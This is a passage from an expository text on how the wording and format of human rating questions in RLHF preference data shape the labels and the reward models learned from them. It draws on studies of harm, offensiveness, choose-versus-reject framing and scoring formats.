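A comparison shows which response is less harmful, but not whether that response is acceptable. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) checked how often this mattered in Anthropic's data. For a random 10% of the 42,000 harmlessness comparisons, they read the conversation containing the preferred response.

| Category | Share | Meaning |
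|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 11.8% | The model refused for safety reasons or explained why the subject was harmful |
| Unhelpful | 44.5% | The model failed to perform, for example by repeating the question or writing nonsense |
| Harmful | 43.7% | The model answered the harmful request or expressed harmful opinions |

Raters picked the more harmful response, and the other one became the preferred response even though they hadn't endorsed it. In nearly half of the cases, the preferred response was harmless only because the model had failed to do anything useful. A model that learned to imitate the preferred responses would therefore see few good examples.

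The wording is only one possible cause of the 88%. The models of 2022 were much weaker than today's and may often have offered two poor responses. The conversations also continued from the more harmful response, which made later turns worse. The audit can't separate these causes because it has no second group of raters who answered a different question. Asking which response was less harmful would also have failed to record when both were bad. Meta, by contrast, collected an extra safety label, which showed that 35% of its safety pairs contained two unsafe responses.

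With "harmful" left undefined, some workers tried to get the model to discuss violent crimes, while one asked what it would write if it were eating alphabet soup. Both kinds of conversation carry equal weight in training. Chehbouni and colleagues also found that words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appeared more often in the harmlessness data than in the helpfulness data. When they trained models on versions of the dataset, how often the models refused harmless requests differed between demographic groups. If a word appears mainly in red-team conversations, a reward model could learn to associate the word itself with harm.

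### Randomly assigned rating questions

None of these companies' documents describes an experiment in which random groups of raters answered different criterion questions about the same pairs. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) reports such experiments, though with paths on a map instead of chatbot responses. Participants learned to drive a delivery vehicle around a grid. They lost 1 point for each move on ordinary road and 2 for each move on brick, and gained 1 for a coin. They earned 50 points for reaching the destination, while hitting a sheep lost them 50 and ended the trip. Participants then compared pairs of short paths, mostly three moves long, that began in the same place.

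People can judge such a path in at least two ways. *Partial return* is the score earned within the path. *Regret* is how far the path falls short of the best possible play, taking into account where the vehicle ends up.

Suppose the destination is six moves to the east. Path A goes three moves west and picks up a coin on the last one, for a score of −2. Path B goes three moves east and scores −3. Partial return favours A by 1 point. But A ends nine moves from the destination and B ends only three away, so the best possible final score is 5 points lower with A. Regret is therefore 5 for A and 0 for B, which makes B the better path.

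The same weighted model applies here, with the score so far and the vehicle's prospects as the qualities. Partial return gives them weights of 1 and 0, while regret gives both a weight of 1. A leads by 1 point on score and trails by 6 on prospects, so its log-odds of being preferred are 1 under partial return and −5 under regret. Its chance of being preferred falls from 73% to less than 1%.

The researchers tested whether a question could push people toward one way of judging. In the first experiment, nine people per condition answered one of three questions, with 50 pairs each. The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?"

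The second experiment, with ten people per condition, added tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random place. With tunnels, regret differs from a third measure, the *change in expected return*, which counts luck. A driver far from the destination is right to enter a tunnel, so entering adds no regret. If the vehicle comes out somewhere worse, though, the change in expected return is negative.

| Experiment | Question | Intended target | Result compared with the neutral question |
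|---|---|---|---|
| No tunnels | "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" | Partial return | Small shift toward the target (p < 0.05) |
| No tunnels | "Which path reflects better decision-making?" | Regret | No significant shift |
| Tunnels | "Which path reflects better decision-making?" | Regret | No significant shift |
| Tunnels | "Which path do you prefer to start with?" | Change in expected return | No significant shift toward the target, but a significant shift toward regret (p < 0.05) |

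Only one of the four questions significantly moved people in the intended direction. The researchers chose the phrase "start with" to draw attention to both the path's score and where it ended, but the question with that phrase moved people significantly toward an unintended measure. Evidently, designers can't assume that a question will have its intended effect.

The regret questions may have had little room to shift people's choices, because even under neutral wording people tended to judge paths by regret more than by partial return. Other methods had stronger effects in the world without tunnels. Showing people each path's partial return or regret shifted their choices significantly toward the measure they saw, and teaching them to calculate either measure had the same effect.

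### Effects on the learned rewards

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also trained reward functions on the labels. They worked out the best way to drive under each one, then scored that driving by the true rules. Random driving scores 0 and the best possible driving scores 1, and they counted anything above 0.9 as near-optimal.

Without tunnels, both targeted questions led to near-optimal driving more often than the neutral question when the training algorithm assumed the matching way of judging. With tunnels, the "start with" question also helped. The decision-making question helped with larger sets of labels but made no difference or did worse with smaller ones.

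However, a closer match between labels and algorithm doesn't always help. People trained to calculate partial return gave labels that fitted it much better, but the rewards learned from their labels performed worse than those learned from the untrained group's labels. The researchers attribute this to a known difficulty in recovering rewards from partial-return data.

The question experiments are fairly weak evidence about the size of any effect. Nine people labeling 50 pairs each produce at most 450 labels per question, and the significance test compares labels pair by pair as if they were independent. If the intraclass correlation were 0.05, as in the earlier example, 450 labels would provide about as much information as 130 independent ones. The comparisons of learned rewards also reuse the same few hundred labels in different random splits, and the researchers judged them by looking at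 the curves, without a significance test.

In the first experiment, they also excluded 33 of 60 participants for failing a quiz about the rules or for preferring a path that hit a sheep to one that didn't. They excluded 50% to 59% of the people in each condition, so the filter probably didn't favour one question by much. But an ordinary labelling project might not exclude so many people.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues are cautious about extending their results to chatbots. Their three measures differ because a path consists of several decisions and ends in a particular place. Most RLHF for language models treats a whole response as a single decision, which largely removes that difference. The researchers expect their methods to be more useful for training language models on longer tasks. For a single response, the experiments support only the broader point that changing one sentence on the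 annotator's screen can change both the labels and the reward learned from them.

### What developers disclose

*Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) examined public documents for the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Gemma and Qwen model families. All the developers aimed for helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness, but they rarely specified which should take priority in a conflict. The public therefore doesn't know how much weight each quality has in the weighted model.

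Chalkidis found that developers were mostly open about the task format, such as whether raters compared or edited responses. They gave much less detail about how they selected and trained raters, and in recent documents they tended not to disclose how they had collected human feedback at all.

According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), raters graded their preferences on a four-point scale from "marginally better" to "significantly better", and Meta trained only on preferences with the top two grades. The lowest grade in Llama 2 had been "negligibly better / unsure", and the new label drops "unsure". The grades show how strongly raters preferred a response, but not how they should weigh a more useful answer against a safer one.

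D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest*, argue that RLHF is partly a form of survey research and should meet similar standards. They find that current practice falls short, including on construct validity (whether a question measures what it is supposed to). They also read OpenAI's technical reports, system cards and product documentation from 2017 onward, and conclude that developers disclose too little for people with different values to evaluate the resulting systems properly. Survey researchers routinely publish their questionnaires, so the comparison seems fair, although companies may worry that publishing detailed guidelines would help competitors.

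The detailed rater instructions published in 2025 and 2026 and discussed in earlier sections come from research datasets. Wang and colleagues, for instance, published both their guideline and their rule for excluding disputed comparisons. They dropped a pair if even its three closest ratings differed by more than 2 points, because they thought the task was probably too subjective or raters had missed something important. Some of those raters may simply have weighed helpfulness and correctness differently. Because the rule is public, other researchers can take that possibility into account when they use the data.

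## Asking about one's own reaction or other people's

A rating question can name a criterion such as offensiveness and still leave open whose reaction counts. Suppose 100 people read a joke about a small religious group. Ten of them belong to the group, and eight of those ten find the joke offensive. So do nine of the other 90. Four questions about the joke have different correct answers:

| Question | What the rater must work out | Correct answer |
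|---|---|---|
| Is this offensive to you? | Their own reaction | Yes for 17 readers, no for 83 |
| Could this offend anyone? | Whether at least one person would object | Yes |
| Would most people find it offensive? | Whether more than half would object | No |
| Would members of the group find it offensive? | How many members would object | Yes, for 80% of them |

Only the first question requires no knowledge of other people. If a developer puts it to a representative sample, the share of "yes" answers estimates how many people object, so no rater has to guess. (Asking "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" also differs from asking whether a post meets written criteria, which a later section covers.)

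The literal answer to the "anyone" question is almost always yes. If 1% of people would object to a text, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 randomly chosen people would, and a more than 99.99% chance with 1,000. Raters therefore have to set their own threshold, perhaps by ignoring objections they consider unreasonable. For the group question, they must similarly decide how many members have to object.

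If the question is only "Is this offensive?", each rater can decide whether to answer for themselves or for other people. Two people with the same reaction to a joke could then give opposite answers. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should respond differently depending on why raters disagree. Personalising the model may make sense if raters have different values, but the developer should fix the question if they have interpreted the criterion differently.

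### Offensive to you, or to anyone

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, asked crowdworkers two of these questions about the same tweets. They wanted to know whether instructions that drew attention to a tweet's dialect or its author's likely race would change how raters labeled African American English (AAE), a dialect common among Black Americans. A classifier they trained on one widely used dataset wrongly flagged 46% of inoffensive AAE tweets as offensive, compared with 9% of inoffensive tweets in white-aligned English.

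They collected five labels for each of 1,351 tweets in each of three conditions, using different workers each time (110, 143 and 81 people). In the dialect condition, the screen named the dialect that an AI system had detected. In the race condition, it described the author of an AAE tweet as likely to be Black. Workers in all three conditions answered whether the post seemed offensive "to you", and then whether it could be considered offensive "to anyone". These are the results for AAE tweets, with "no" scored as 0, "maybe" as 0.5 and "yes" as 1:

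| Condition | Offensive to | No | Maybe | Yes | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | You | 60.6% | 12.5% | 26.9% | 0.33 |
| Control | Anyone | 32.3% | 25.1% | 42.5% | 0.55 |
| Dialect | You | 64.0% | 12.8% | 23.2% | 0.30 |
| Dialect | Anyone | 44.1% | 22.7% | 33.1% | 0.44 |
| Race | You | 67.0% | 15.0% | 18.0% | 0.25 |
| Race | Anyone | 41.4% | 28.4% | 30.1% | 0.44 |

In the control condition, mean scores on the "anyone" and "to you" questions differed by 0.22. The extra instructions about dialect and race each lowered the "anyone" score by half as much, 0.11. The race instructions also significantly lowered the "to you" score, but the dialect instructions did not. Perhaps knowing a tweet's dialect helps workers judge how its usual audience would take it, but is less useful for judging how they feel themselves.

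Only the size of the 0.22 gap is informative, because its direction is expected. A worker who finds a tweet offensive counts as someone who does, so a consistent worker who answers "yes" to the first question must also answer "yes" to the second.

The same workers answered both questions, on one screen and in a fixed order, so the gap is also not a randomised wording effect. Seeing the questions together may have encouraged them to give different answers. If each worker had seen only one question, some might have answered the "anyone" question with their own reaction, or used the "to you" question to flag tweets that would bother others. Either habit would make the gap smaller.

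The instructions told workers to consider "a broad set of people from different backgrounds", while the on-screen question used the word "anyone". Depending on which wording they followed, workers might have looked for objections from a range of people or treated a single objector as enough.

The comparison between conditions is closer to a proper experiment, although Sap and colleagues don't mention assigning workers at random. Workers could label as many tweets as they liked, so some probably supplied far more labels than others. As a rough check, if half the tweets were in AAE, workers shared them equally, and the intraclass correlation was 0.05, as in the earlier example, the standard error for the comparison between the control and race conditions would be about 0.017, and the drop of 0.11 would still be clear. The cause of the drop is less clear. Both sets of extra instructions also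 told workers that certain words are usually less toxic when a minority uses them, so some workers may have been following that hint.

Workers agreed with one another 76% of the time on the "anyone" question and 74% of the time on the "to you" question, with kappas of 0.48 and 0.30. These figures imply that chance alone would produce 54% agreement on the first question and 63% on the second, presumably because more of the "to you" answers were "no". Two workers who disagree on the "to you" question can both be right, because each is reporting their own reaction. If they disagree about whether anyone could object, either one of them is wrong or they used different thresholds.

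### A high correlation and a large gap

Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, asked both questions again, this time on a numerical scale. In one study, 641 people rated the same 15 posts. In another, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six raters of varied race and politics for each post. Answers to the two questions correlated at 0.86, and the researchers averaged them into a single offensiveness score.

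Answers to two questions can correlate highly even when the scores for one are consistently higher. Suppose a rater gives five posts scores of 1, 1, 2, 3 and 4 for "to you", and 2, 2, 3, 4 and 5 for "to anyone". The correlation is 1 because every "to anyone" score is exactly one point higher. If a platform removes posts that score at least 3, it removes two of the five under the first question and three under the second.

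The correlation of 0.86 is also partly due to the choice of posts. Some were racist towards Black people, some were in AAE and some were merely vulgar. The racist posts received much higher ratings than the rest, and combining such different posts raises the correlation. Within each type it was lower, at 0.75 for the racist posts, 0.77 for AAE and 0.70 for vulgar posts. At 0.70, the answers to one question account for only about half of the variation in answers to the other.

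The raters also scored how racist each post was in their own opinion. For the racist posts, this score correlated at 0.79 with the "to you" answers and 0.70 with the "anyone" answers. That makes sense, since raters' opinions should match their own reactions more closely than their guesses about other people's.

Averaging the answers to the two questions is reasonable for ranking posts, but the average is hard to interpret as a level of offensiveness. For the control scores from the 2019 experiment, it would be 0.44, which measures neither raters' own reactions nor their guesses about other people's. Averaging could also hide differences between groups of raters. Sap and colleagues were surprised to find no significant difference between Black and white raters in how offensive they rated AAE posts. They tested this only on the combined score, so more similar guesses about others may have masked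 a difference in personal reactions.

### Differences between groups of raters

A dataset of AI-generated images gives some reason to take that possibility seriously. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) recruited people from 30 combinations of gender, age and ethnicity to judge 1,000 images, each shown with the prompt that produced it. The main results cover 637 raters, who judged about 50 images each. For each image, they scored from 0 to 4 how harmful or offensive they found it, and then, on the same scale, how harmful or offensive they thought other people would find it.

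| Raters | Harmful to you | Harmful to others | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.85 | 1.24 | 0.39 |
| Women | 1.08 | 1.33 | 0.25 |
| Black | 1.20 | 1.35 | 0.15 |
| East Asian | 0.91 | 1.24 | 0.33 |
| Latinx | 0.90 | 1.32 | 0.42 |
| South Asian | 1.04 | 1.36 | 0.32 |
| White | 0.77 | 1.15 | 0.38 |

Every group gave higher scores for other people than for themselves, but by different amounts, which brought the groups' scores closer together on the question about others. The difference between Black and white raters fell from 0.43 to 0.20, and the difference between women and men fell from 0.23 to 0.09. One would expect this if all the raters were trying to estimate the same thing. Asking for personal reactions is therefore the better way for a developer to find out whether an image affects some groups more than others, because asking about other people hides much of the difference.

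As in the 2019 experiment, the same raters answered both questions in a fixed order. The checks on rater quality may also have widened the gap slightly. When reviewing suspicious raters, the researchers treated it as a sign of low effort if someone consistently gave matching answers to the two questions. Some of the people they excluded may honestly have expected others to react as they did.

For several later analyses, Rastogi and colleagues used the higher of each rater's two scores. If a rater gave an image 0 for themselves and 3 for others, the image's score from that rater would be 3, whereas averaging would give 1.5. Taking the higher score can make images look more harmful than either question alone would, but never less harmful. This may suit a cautious safety test, but it mixes raters' reports of their own reactions with their predictions of other people's.

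### Predicting another party's reaction

Answers to "Would this offend other people?" are hard to check because the question doesn't specify which people. Answers about a named group are easier to check, since researchers can ask the group. Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues did this with Democrats, Republicans and Independents in the United States in *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers* (2023). They call a prediction of someone else's reaction "vicarious offense".

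The researchers used 2,310 YouTube comments on videos from CNN, Fox News and MSNBC. Of these, 1,110 were a general sample, 600 contained the word "abortion" and 600 contained "gun". About 20 people rated each comment, including at least six from each of three political groups. The raters said how offensive they found the comment and how offensive they thought each of the other two groups would find it. The researchers then took the majority answer within each group and calculated kappas.

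A useful baseline is how well each group would have done by assuming that everyone else shared its own reactions. For the general sample, the kappas with the target group's actual reactions were:

| Who predicted whom | Predictors' own reactions | Their predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats predicting Republicans | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Republicans predicting Democrats | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| Independents predicting Democrats | 0.43 | 0.46 |
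| Democrats predicting Independents | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Independents predicting Republicans | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Republicans predicting Independents | 0.39 | 0.37 |

People's predictions of another group's views were hardly more accurate than their own reactions as a guide to those views, and in two cases they were less accurate. Asking people to imagine the other group's view seems to have added almost no information.

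Predictions were even less accurate for comments on abortion, with kappas from −0.05 to 0.18. Independents and Republicans reacted fairly similarly to these comments (0.36), but their predictions of each other's reactions reached only 0.15 and 0.18, apparently because they expected more disagreement than there was.

On guns, kappa was close to zero for every prediction, but also for every comparison of the groups' own reactions. Political differences don't easily explain this, since Democrats and Independents agreed moderately in general but no better than chance about guns. The kappas may be low simply because nearly all the comments got the same label, so the gun results are weak evidence about how well the groups understand one another.

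Different groups made some of the same errors. In the general sample, Democrats and Independents agreed with each other about what would offend Republicans (0.49) more than either group agreed with Republicans themselves. The pattern was more extreme for the abortion comments, where Republicans and Independents agreed with each other about what would offend Democrats (kappa of 0.57) but matched Democrats' actual reactions no better than chance. Weerasooriya and colleagues warn that a team of moderators could agree about what offends an absent group and still be wrong.

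These figures probably understate the predictions' accuracy somewhat, because the target was noisy. Suppose 60% of Republicans would find a comment offensive. In a random panel of seven Republicans, the majority would still say "not offensive" 29% of the time. Even someone who knew exactly what Republicans thought would then be marked wrong. But the same noise affects the comparison with the predictors' own reactions, so it doesn't explain why predicting helped so little.

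In *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective* (2024), Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues reanalysed the data to see whether one group could stand in for another, which would let a project save money by recruiting fewer people from the second group. They conclude that Independents can effectively approximate the views of both parties. The evidence seems thin, because in the general sample Independents' own reactions matched the two parties' about as well as their predictions did. Pandita and colleagues also caution that most people may not notice offensive content aimed at a marginal group.

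The two papers also differ on which group predicts worst. The first names Republicans, while the second describes Democrats as the most isolated. The mix of topics may explain part of the difference. Democrats predicted Independents better than Republicans did in the general sample, but worse on comments about abortion, which the second paper pools with the rest. Because the ranking depends on the topic, it is a poor guide to whom a new project should recruit.

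Even a perfect estimate of a group's average rating does little to predict how any one member will rate a text. In *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divide a person's judgment of a text into a general baseline, a shift associated with their demographic profile, and an individual remainder. Across three datasets, no single demographic characteristic explained more than 6.2% of the variation in labels for the same text. Two people from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two people from different groups. Differences between groups can still be real and important, but researchers need many raters from each group to measure them.

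### Asking what most users would prefer

All of these studies asked about offence or harm, and none randomly assigned raters to one perspective. Developers who collect preference labels also have to choose whose reaction to ask about. The memory study and Lambert's instructions both asked for raters' own preferences, but a developer could instead ask which response most users would prefer.

Asking raters which response most users would prefer can distort a reward model even if they answer correctly. Suppose 65% of users prefer response A to response B. If a representative group of raters reports its own preferences, A wins 65% of the labels, and the Bradley–Terry model gives A a reward 0.62 higher than B's. If the raters are instead asked what most users would prefer, and 95% correctly pick A, the gap grows to 2.94. The reward model would then treat a modest majority as a near-consensus,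 and the preferences of the other 35% of users would almost disappear from the data. This exaggeration grows as raters get better at guessing the majority view.

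## Picking the better response, picking the worse one, or scoring each

A developer can ask raters to pick the better of two responses or the worse one. Preference training usually treats the answers as interchangeable: if a rater says that B is worse, the developer records A as preferred. Anthropic did this with its red-team workers, who picked the more harmful response. The practice rests on an assumption:

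P(choose A) + P(reject A) = 1

P(choose A) is the probability that a rater picks A when asked for the better response, and P(reject A) is the probability that a rater picks A when asked for the worse one.

Suppose 60% of raters pick A as the better response, but 52% of a similar group pick A as the worse one. The two shares add up to 112%, and the two questions produce opposite majority labels. A Bradley–Terry model would put A ahead by 0.41 log-odds if fitted to the first group's answers, and behind by 0.08 if fitted to the second group's.

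### Shafir's custody problem

The psychologist Eldar Shafir reported results like these in 1993. In one of his problems, 170 people imagined serving on a jury that had to give one parent sole custody of a child. Parent A had average income, health and working hours, a reasonable rapport with the child and a relatively stable social life. Parent B had an above-average income and a very close relationship with the child, but travelled a lot for work and had minor health problems and an extremely active social life.

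In *Choosing, rejecting, and closely replicating, 30 years later*, Shafir and Cheek (2024) recount that 64% of the people who had to award custody picked Parent B. Of those who had to deny custody to one parent, 55% also picked B, so the two shares add up to 119%.

Shafir called an option like Parent B "enriched", because it has more good and more bad features, and an option like Parent A "impoverished". He explained the result by *compatibility*. People give more weight to strengths when choosing an option and to weaknesses when rejecting one, and an enriched option has more of both.

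A version of the weighted model from earlier shows how this could work:

log-odds of preferring the enriched option = uS − vW

S is how much greater the enriched option's strengths are, W is how much worse its weaknesses are, and u and v are the weights. Suppose S is 1.3 and W is 1.12. If people choosing an option use weights of 1 and 0.8, the log-odds is 0.40, and 60% choose the enriched option. If people rejecting an option swap the weights, the log-odds is −0.08, and 52% reject the enriched option. These are the figures in the example above.

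### Wedell's rival account

In 1997 Douglas Wedell proposed a different explanation, *accentuation*: people feel more need to justify a choice than a rejection, so every difference between the options matters more when they choose. In the formula, choosing multiplies both weights by the same number. Doubling them would change a log-odds of 0.5 to 1, raising support for the enriched option from 62% to 73%, and a log-odds of −0.5 to −1, lowering support from 38% to 27%.

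In this simple form, accentuation makes majorities larger or smaller but can't reverse them. Compatibility can.

The two accounts also make different predictions about enriched options that people like less than the plain alternative. Compatibility predicts that the shares of people choosing and rejecting such an option will still add up to more than 100%, while accentuation predicts that they will add up to less. In *Accentuation explains the difference between choice and rejection better than compatibility*, Ganzach (2025) calls for a preregistered experiment on such pairs. His 1995 results fit accentuation, though he had not designed that study to compare the accounts.

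Ganzach says that both explanations fit Shafir's original results equally well, because the enriched options in Shafir's problems were the more attractive ones. But in one problem, the enriched option was the less attractive one. Only 21% of participants chose the enriched candidate when asked to vote for someone, and 92% voted against that candidate when asked to vote against someone. The two figures add up to 113%, which is above 100%, as compatibility predicts.

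### The replications

Klein and colleagues (2018) repeated the custody problem with 7,901 people in *Many Labs 2*, a project that reran 28 psychology findings in many countries. In their sample, 45.5% awarded custody to the enriched parent and 47.6% denied that parent custody. The sum was 93%, significantly below 100%, whereas Shafir's was above 100%. The effect was small (d = −0.13, against 0.35 in the original).

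Shafir objected that the project had tested only one of his eight problems, that the meaning of the parents' attributes might have changed, and that the researchers hadn't varied the order of the parents. The last objection matters for preference labels too. If the average parent always came first, and 7% of participants picked the first parent whatever the question was, the enriched parent's shares would add up to 93% even with everyone else answering consistently.

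Chandrashekar, Weber and colleagues (2021) repeated all eight problems in *Accentuation and compatibility*. They recruited 1,026 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and randomly assigned them to choose or reject throughout. Seven problems had two options. The table shows the percentage who picked the enriched option:

| Problem | Chose it, 1993 | Rejected it, 1993 | Sum, 1993 | Chose it, 2021 | Rejected it, 2021 | Sum, 2021 |
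|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custody | 64 | 55 | 119 | 54.3 | 47.5 | 101.8 |
| Vacation | 67 | 48 | 115 | 44.4 | 51.4 | 95.8 |
| Course | 75 | 35 | 110 | 54.5 | 40.6 | 95.1 |
| First lottery | 75 | 50 | 125 | 81.7 | 31.3 | 113.0 |
| Second lottery | 77 | 40 | 117 | 85.2 | 33.4 | 118.6 |
| Ice cream | 72 | 45 | 117 | 56.4 | 46.9 | 103.3 |
| Election | 21 | 92 | 113 | 9.3 | 70.9 | 80.2 |

Shafir's effect appeared again only in the two lottery problems. The election problem and the eighth problem, which had three lotteries, showed significant effects in the opposite direction. The remaining four showed no clear effect. Across all eight, the average effect was close to zero (d = −0.01, 95% confidence interval −0.06 to 0.03).

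Even in 1993, the custody problem was the only one of these seven in which a majority chose the enriched option when asked which to choose and a majority rejected it when asked which to reject. In the other six, the question changed the size of the majority or, for the first lottery, turned it into a tie.

The 2021 results fit accentuation better. The enriched option's sum was well above 100% where people clearly liked it, well below 100% where they clearly disliked it, and near 100% elsewhere. Chandrashekar and colleagues found strong statistical support for this pattern across the seven two-option problems, whether they measured attractiveness by people's overall choices or by ratings that participants gave after each decision.

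### Mistakes that look like a framing effect

Ganzach shows in a short derivation that the same pattern could arise simply because people make more mistakes when they reject than when they choose. If rejections are noisy, the preferences they imply move toward 50–50, so the share of people who choose the more popular option and the share who reject it add up to more than 100%.

He gives no error rate, but 23% would fit the 2021 data well. Suppose everyone in the choosing group answered correctly, while 23% of the rejecting group clicked the option they wanted to keep. In the election problem, 9.3% of the choosing group picked the enriched candidate, so 28% of the rejecting group would appear to prefer that candidate (0.093 × 0.77 + 0.907 × 0.23). The actual figure was 29%. With the same error rate, the calculated figure is within 2.5 points of the actual one in every other two-option problem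 except the one about courses.

The lottery results make mistakes a plausible explanation. Ganzach describes an enriched lottery, with a 60% chance of winning $100 and a 40% chance of losing $5, and another with a 20% chance of winning $50. The first is worth $58 on average and the second $10, yet about a third of the people who had to give up a lottery gave up the enriched one. But this doesn't prove that mistakes were the cause, since accentuation would produce much the same numbers.

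Ganzach suggests that Mechanical Turk workers put less effort into the harder rejection task than Shafir's Princeton students did. Many preference raters are also crowdworkers, so a developer who asks for the worse response may get noisier labels.

### Updated problems

Shafir and Cheek argue that the original materials had become outdated. They asked people to rate parental attributes from −5 to 5 and found that average working hours and a reasonable rapport with the child, once neutral, now seemed quite positive. They then wrote two new custody problems with a more neutral average parent.

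In the first, with 552 participants, 71% awarded custody to the enriched parent and 57% denied it, for a sum of 128%. In the second, with 564 participants, the sum was 119%. Random mistakes can't easily explain the first result. They could pull support for the enriched parent from 71% toward 50%, but the rejecting group's answers imply only 43% support. More than half of that group would have to misread the question to produce that figure.

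This is good evidence that choosing and rejecting can yield opposite majorities, but the researchers built the pairs for that purpose, so it doesn't show how often such pairs turn up by chance. It's also impossible to measure how much the attributes have changed since 1993, because Shafir's original ratings no longer exist. Chandrashekar and Feldman (2025), in *On the process and value of direct close replications*, reply that researchers need to rerun the original materials to learn which findings depend on when the study was run.

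### Which AI responses might be affected

Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a wool rug. Response A gives four detailed methods, but one uses bleach, which damages wool. Response B says to blot the stain with cold water and call a cleaner. If compatibility applies, raters asked for the better response will give more weight to A's detail, and raters asked for the worse one will give more weight to the bleach. A reward model trained on labels from the first question would favour detailed but risky answers more than one trained on labels from the second. The choice of question should have little effect when both answers are similarly plain.

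Accentuation and noisy rejection matter most when one response is clearly better. Asking annotators to reject the worse response leaves the majority label the same, but the reward model learns a smaller gap between the two responses. In the 2021 version of the second lottery problem, the choosing group's answers correspond to a Bradley–Terry gap of 1.75, and the rejecting group's to 0.69.

The direction may change when both responses are poor. *Binary choice under instructions to select versus reject* found that differences between options affected choices more when people selected one of two good options or rejected one of two bad ones. Asking for the worse response might therefore produce clearer labels in Anthropic's red-team data, where Chehbouni and colleagues found that most of the preferred responses were harmful or useless.

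All of this extrapolates from experiments about parents and lotteries. No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned raters to pick either the better or the worse of the same two AI responses, so the application to preference labels is untested. A basic experiment would cost little. With 180 raters per question, the standard error of one pair's sum would be about 5 points, small enough to give a fair chance of detecting a sum of 112%. The researchers would need to randomise the responses' positions and include both mixed pairs and pairs with a clear winner.

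Tests on language models come closer, though they don't answer the question either. Ahn and Yin (2025), in *Prompt-Reverse Inconsistency*, gave models a question with several candidate answers and asked either which were correct or which were incorrect. The models' replies to the two versions often conflicted. But correctness is a matter of fact, whereas which of two responses is better may depend on how a rater weighs their qualities.

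Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) tested 25 model judges on reworded instructions in *JudgeSense*, including instructions to pick the better of two responses. They left out reversed questions because they wanted both instructions in each pair to mean the same thing. They had seen the problem in an earlier version of the benchmark, where one instruction swapped the meaning of the answers and made every judge look more inconsistent than it was.

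### Scoring responses one at a time

Instead of asking raters to pick the better or worse response, developers can have them score each one separately. If A gets 4 out of 5 and B gets 3, the developer records A as preferred. This assumes that people would also pick A if they saw the two together.

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) checked this assumption in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*. They took 720 items from Anthropic's data, half from the helpfulness set and half from the harmlessness set. They recruited 33 annotators through a graduate computer science course, and two people labelled each item. The annotators scored single responses for quality from 1 to 5. At another time, the same people saw the responses in pairs and picked A, B or neither. The researchers deliberately left "quality" undefined.

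Neither format produced clearly better agreement between annotators. Weighted kappa was 0.48 for the single scores and 0.43 for the pairwise answers, which also recorded how much better the preferred response was. When the researchers converted the single scores into preferences, two annotators agreed on A, B or no preference 54% of the time, compared with 59% when annotators judged pairs directly. These results give little support to the assumption, often made by developers, that comparisons are more reliable than scores.

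The labels themselves differed more. An annotator's scores and pairwise choice matched for only 60% of items. In another 28%, one format showed a preference and the other a tie. In the remaining 12%, the annotator favoured a different response in each format. One annotator's answers therefore matched across formats about as often as two annotators' pairwise choices matched each other, although reversals were less common across formats (12%) than between annotators (19%).

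Some of this is ordinary inconsistency. Dsouza and Kovatchev didn't have anyone repeat the same format, so we can't tell from their data how much the format added to it. For comparison, the figure in the memory study was 68% when the instructions didn't change.

The items that caused disagreement also changed with the format. Only about a quarter of the items with large disagreements in one format had them in the other. Each item had only two annotators, so chance could account for much of this, but the result still suggests that a developer shouldn't discard an item as too ambiguous after trying only one format.

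Whether annotators see the other response may matter as much as the type of answer they give. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), annotators scored responses from 1 to 7, either one at a time or with both on screen. The preferences implied by the two sets of scores differed on 58% of 500 comparisons. The researchers suggest that annotators notice different qualities when they have something to compare. For example, a factual error may be easier to spot when the other response gives a different date. Ties may also have raised the figure, because a small change in one score can create or break a tie.

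### Small differences and forced choices

When raters score each response separately, their scores often can't separate similar responses. If a rater would give A 3.4 and B 3.1, both get 3 on a five-point scale. A comparison can reveal the small preference that rounding hides, but it can also force a rater to state a preference they don't have.

In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), an AI judge scored responses from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, and 67% of pairs tied. On 7,000 pairs, asking GPT-5 to compare the responses directly led to substantially better decisions than comparing its separate scores. The direct comparison allowed ties, so GPT-5 didn't have to choose a winner for every pair.

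In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), comparisons by two smaller models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, were less useful. Their average scores for the two sets of responses differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points on a 10-point scale, and neither difference was significant. The models still picked winners in pairwise comparisons, but often changed their verdicts when asked again. The sample was only 29 pairs. Human raters may behave differently, but a developer can guard against the same problem by offering a tie option or repeating some comparisons.

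### Best–worst scaling

In best–worst scaling, a rater sees several items, usually four, and picks the one with the most of some quality and the one with the least. If the rater picks A as best and D as worst, A beats B, C and D, and both B and C beat D. These two picks settle five of the six possible comparisons, leaving only B against C. With just two responses, the method is the same as an ordinary choice, because picking the best also determines the worst.

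Hada, Sudhir and colleagues (2021) used the method to build *Ruddit*, a dataset of 6,000 Reddit comments. Workers saw four comments at a time and picked the most and least offensive. Each comment appeared in eight different sets, and six people judged each set, which gave 48 judgments per comment. The score was:

score = share of times picked as most offensive − share of times picked as least offensive

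A comment that workers picked as most offensive 20 times and as least offensive 4 times would score (20 − 4)/48, or 0.33. Scores run from −1 to 1.

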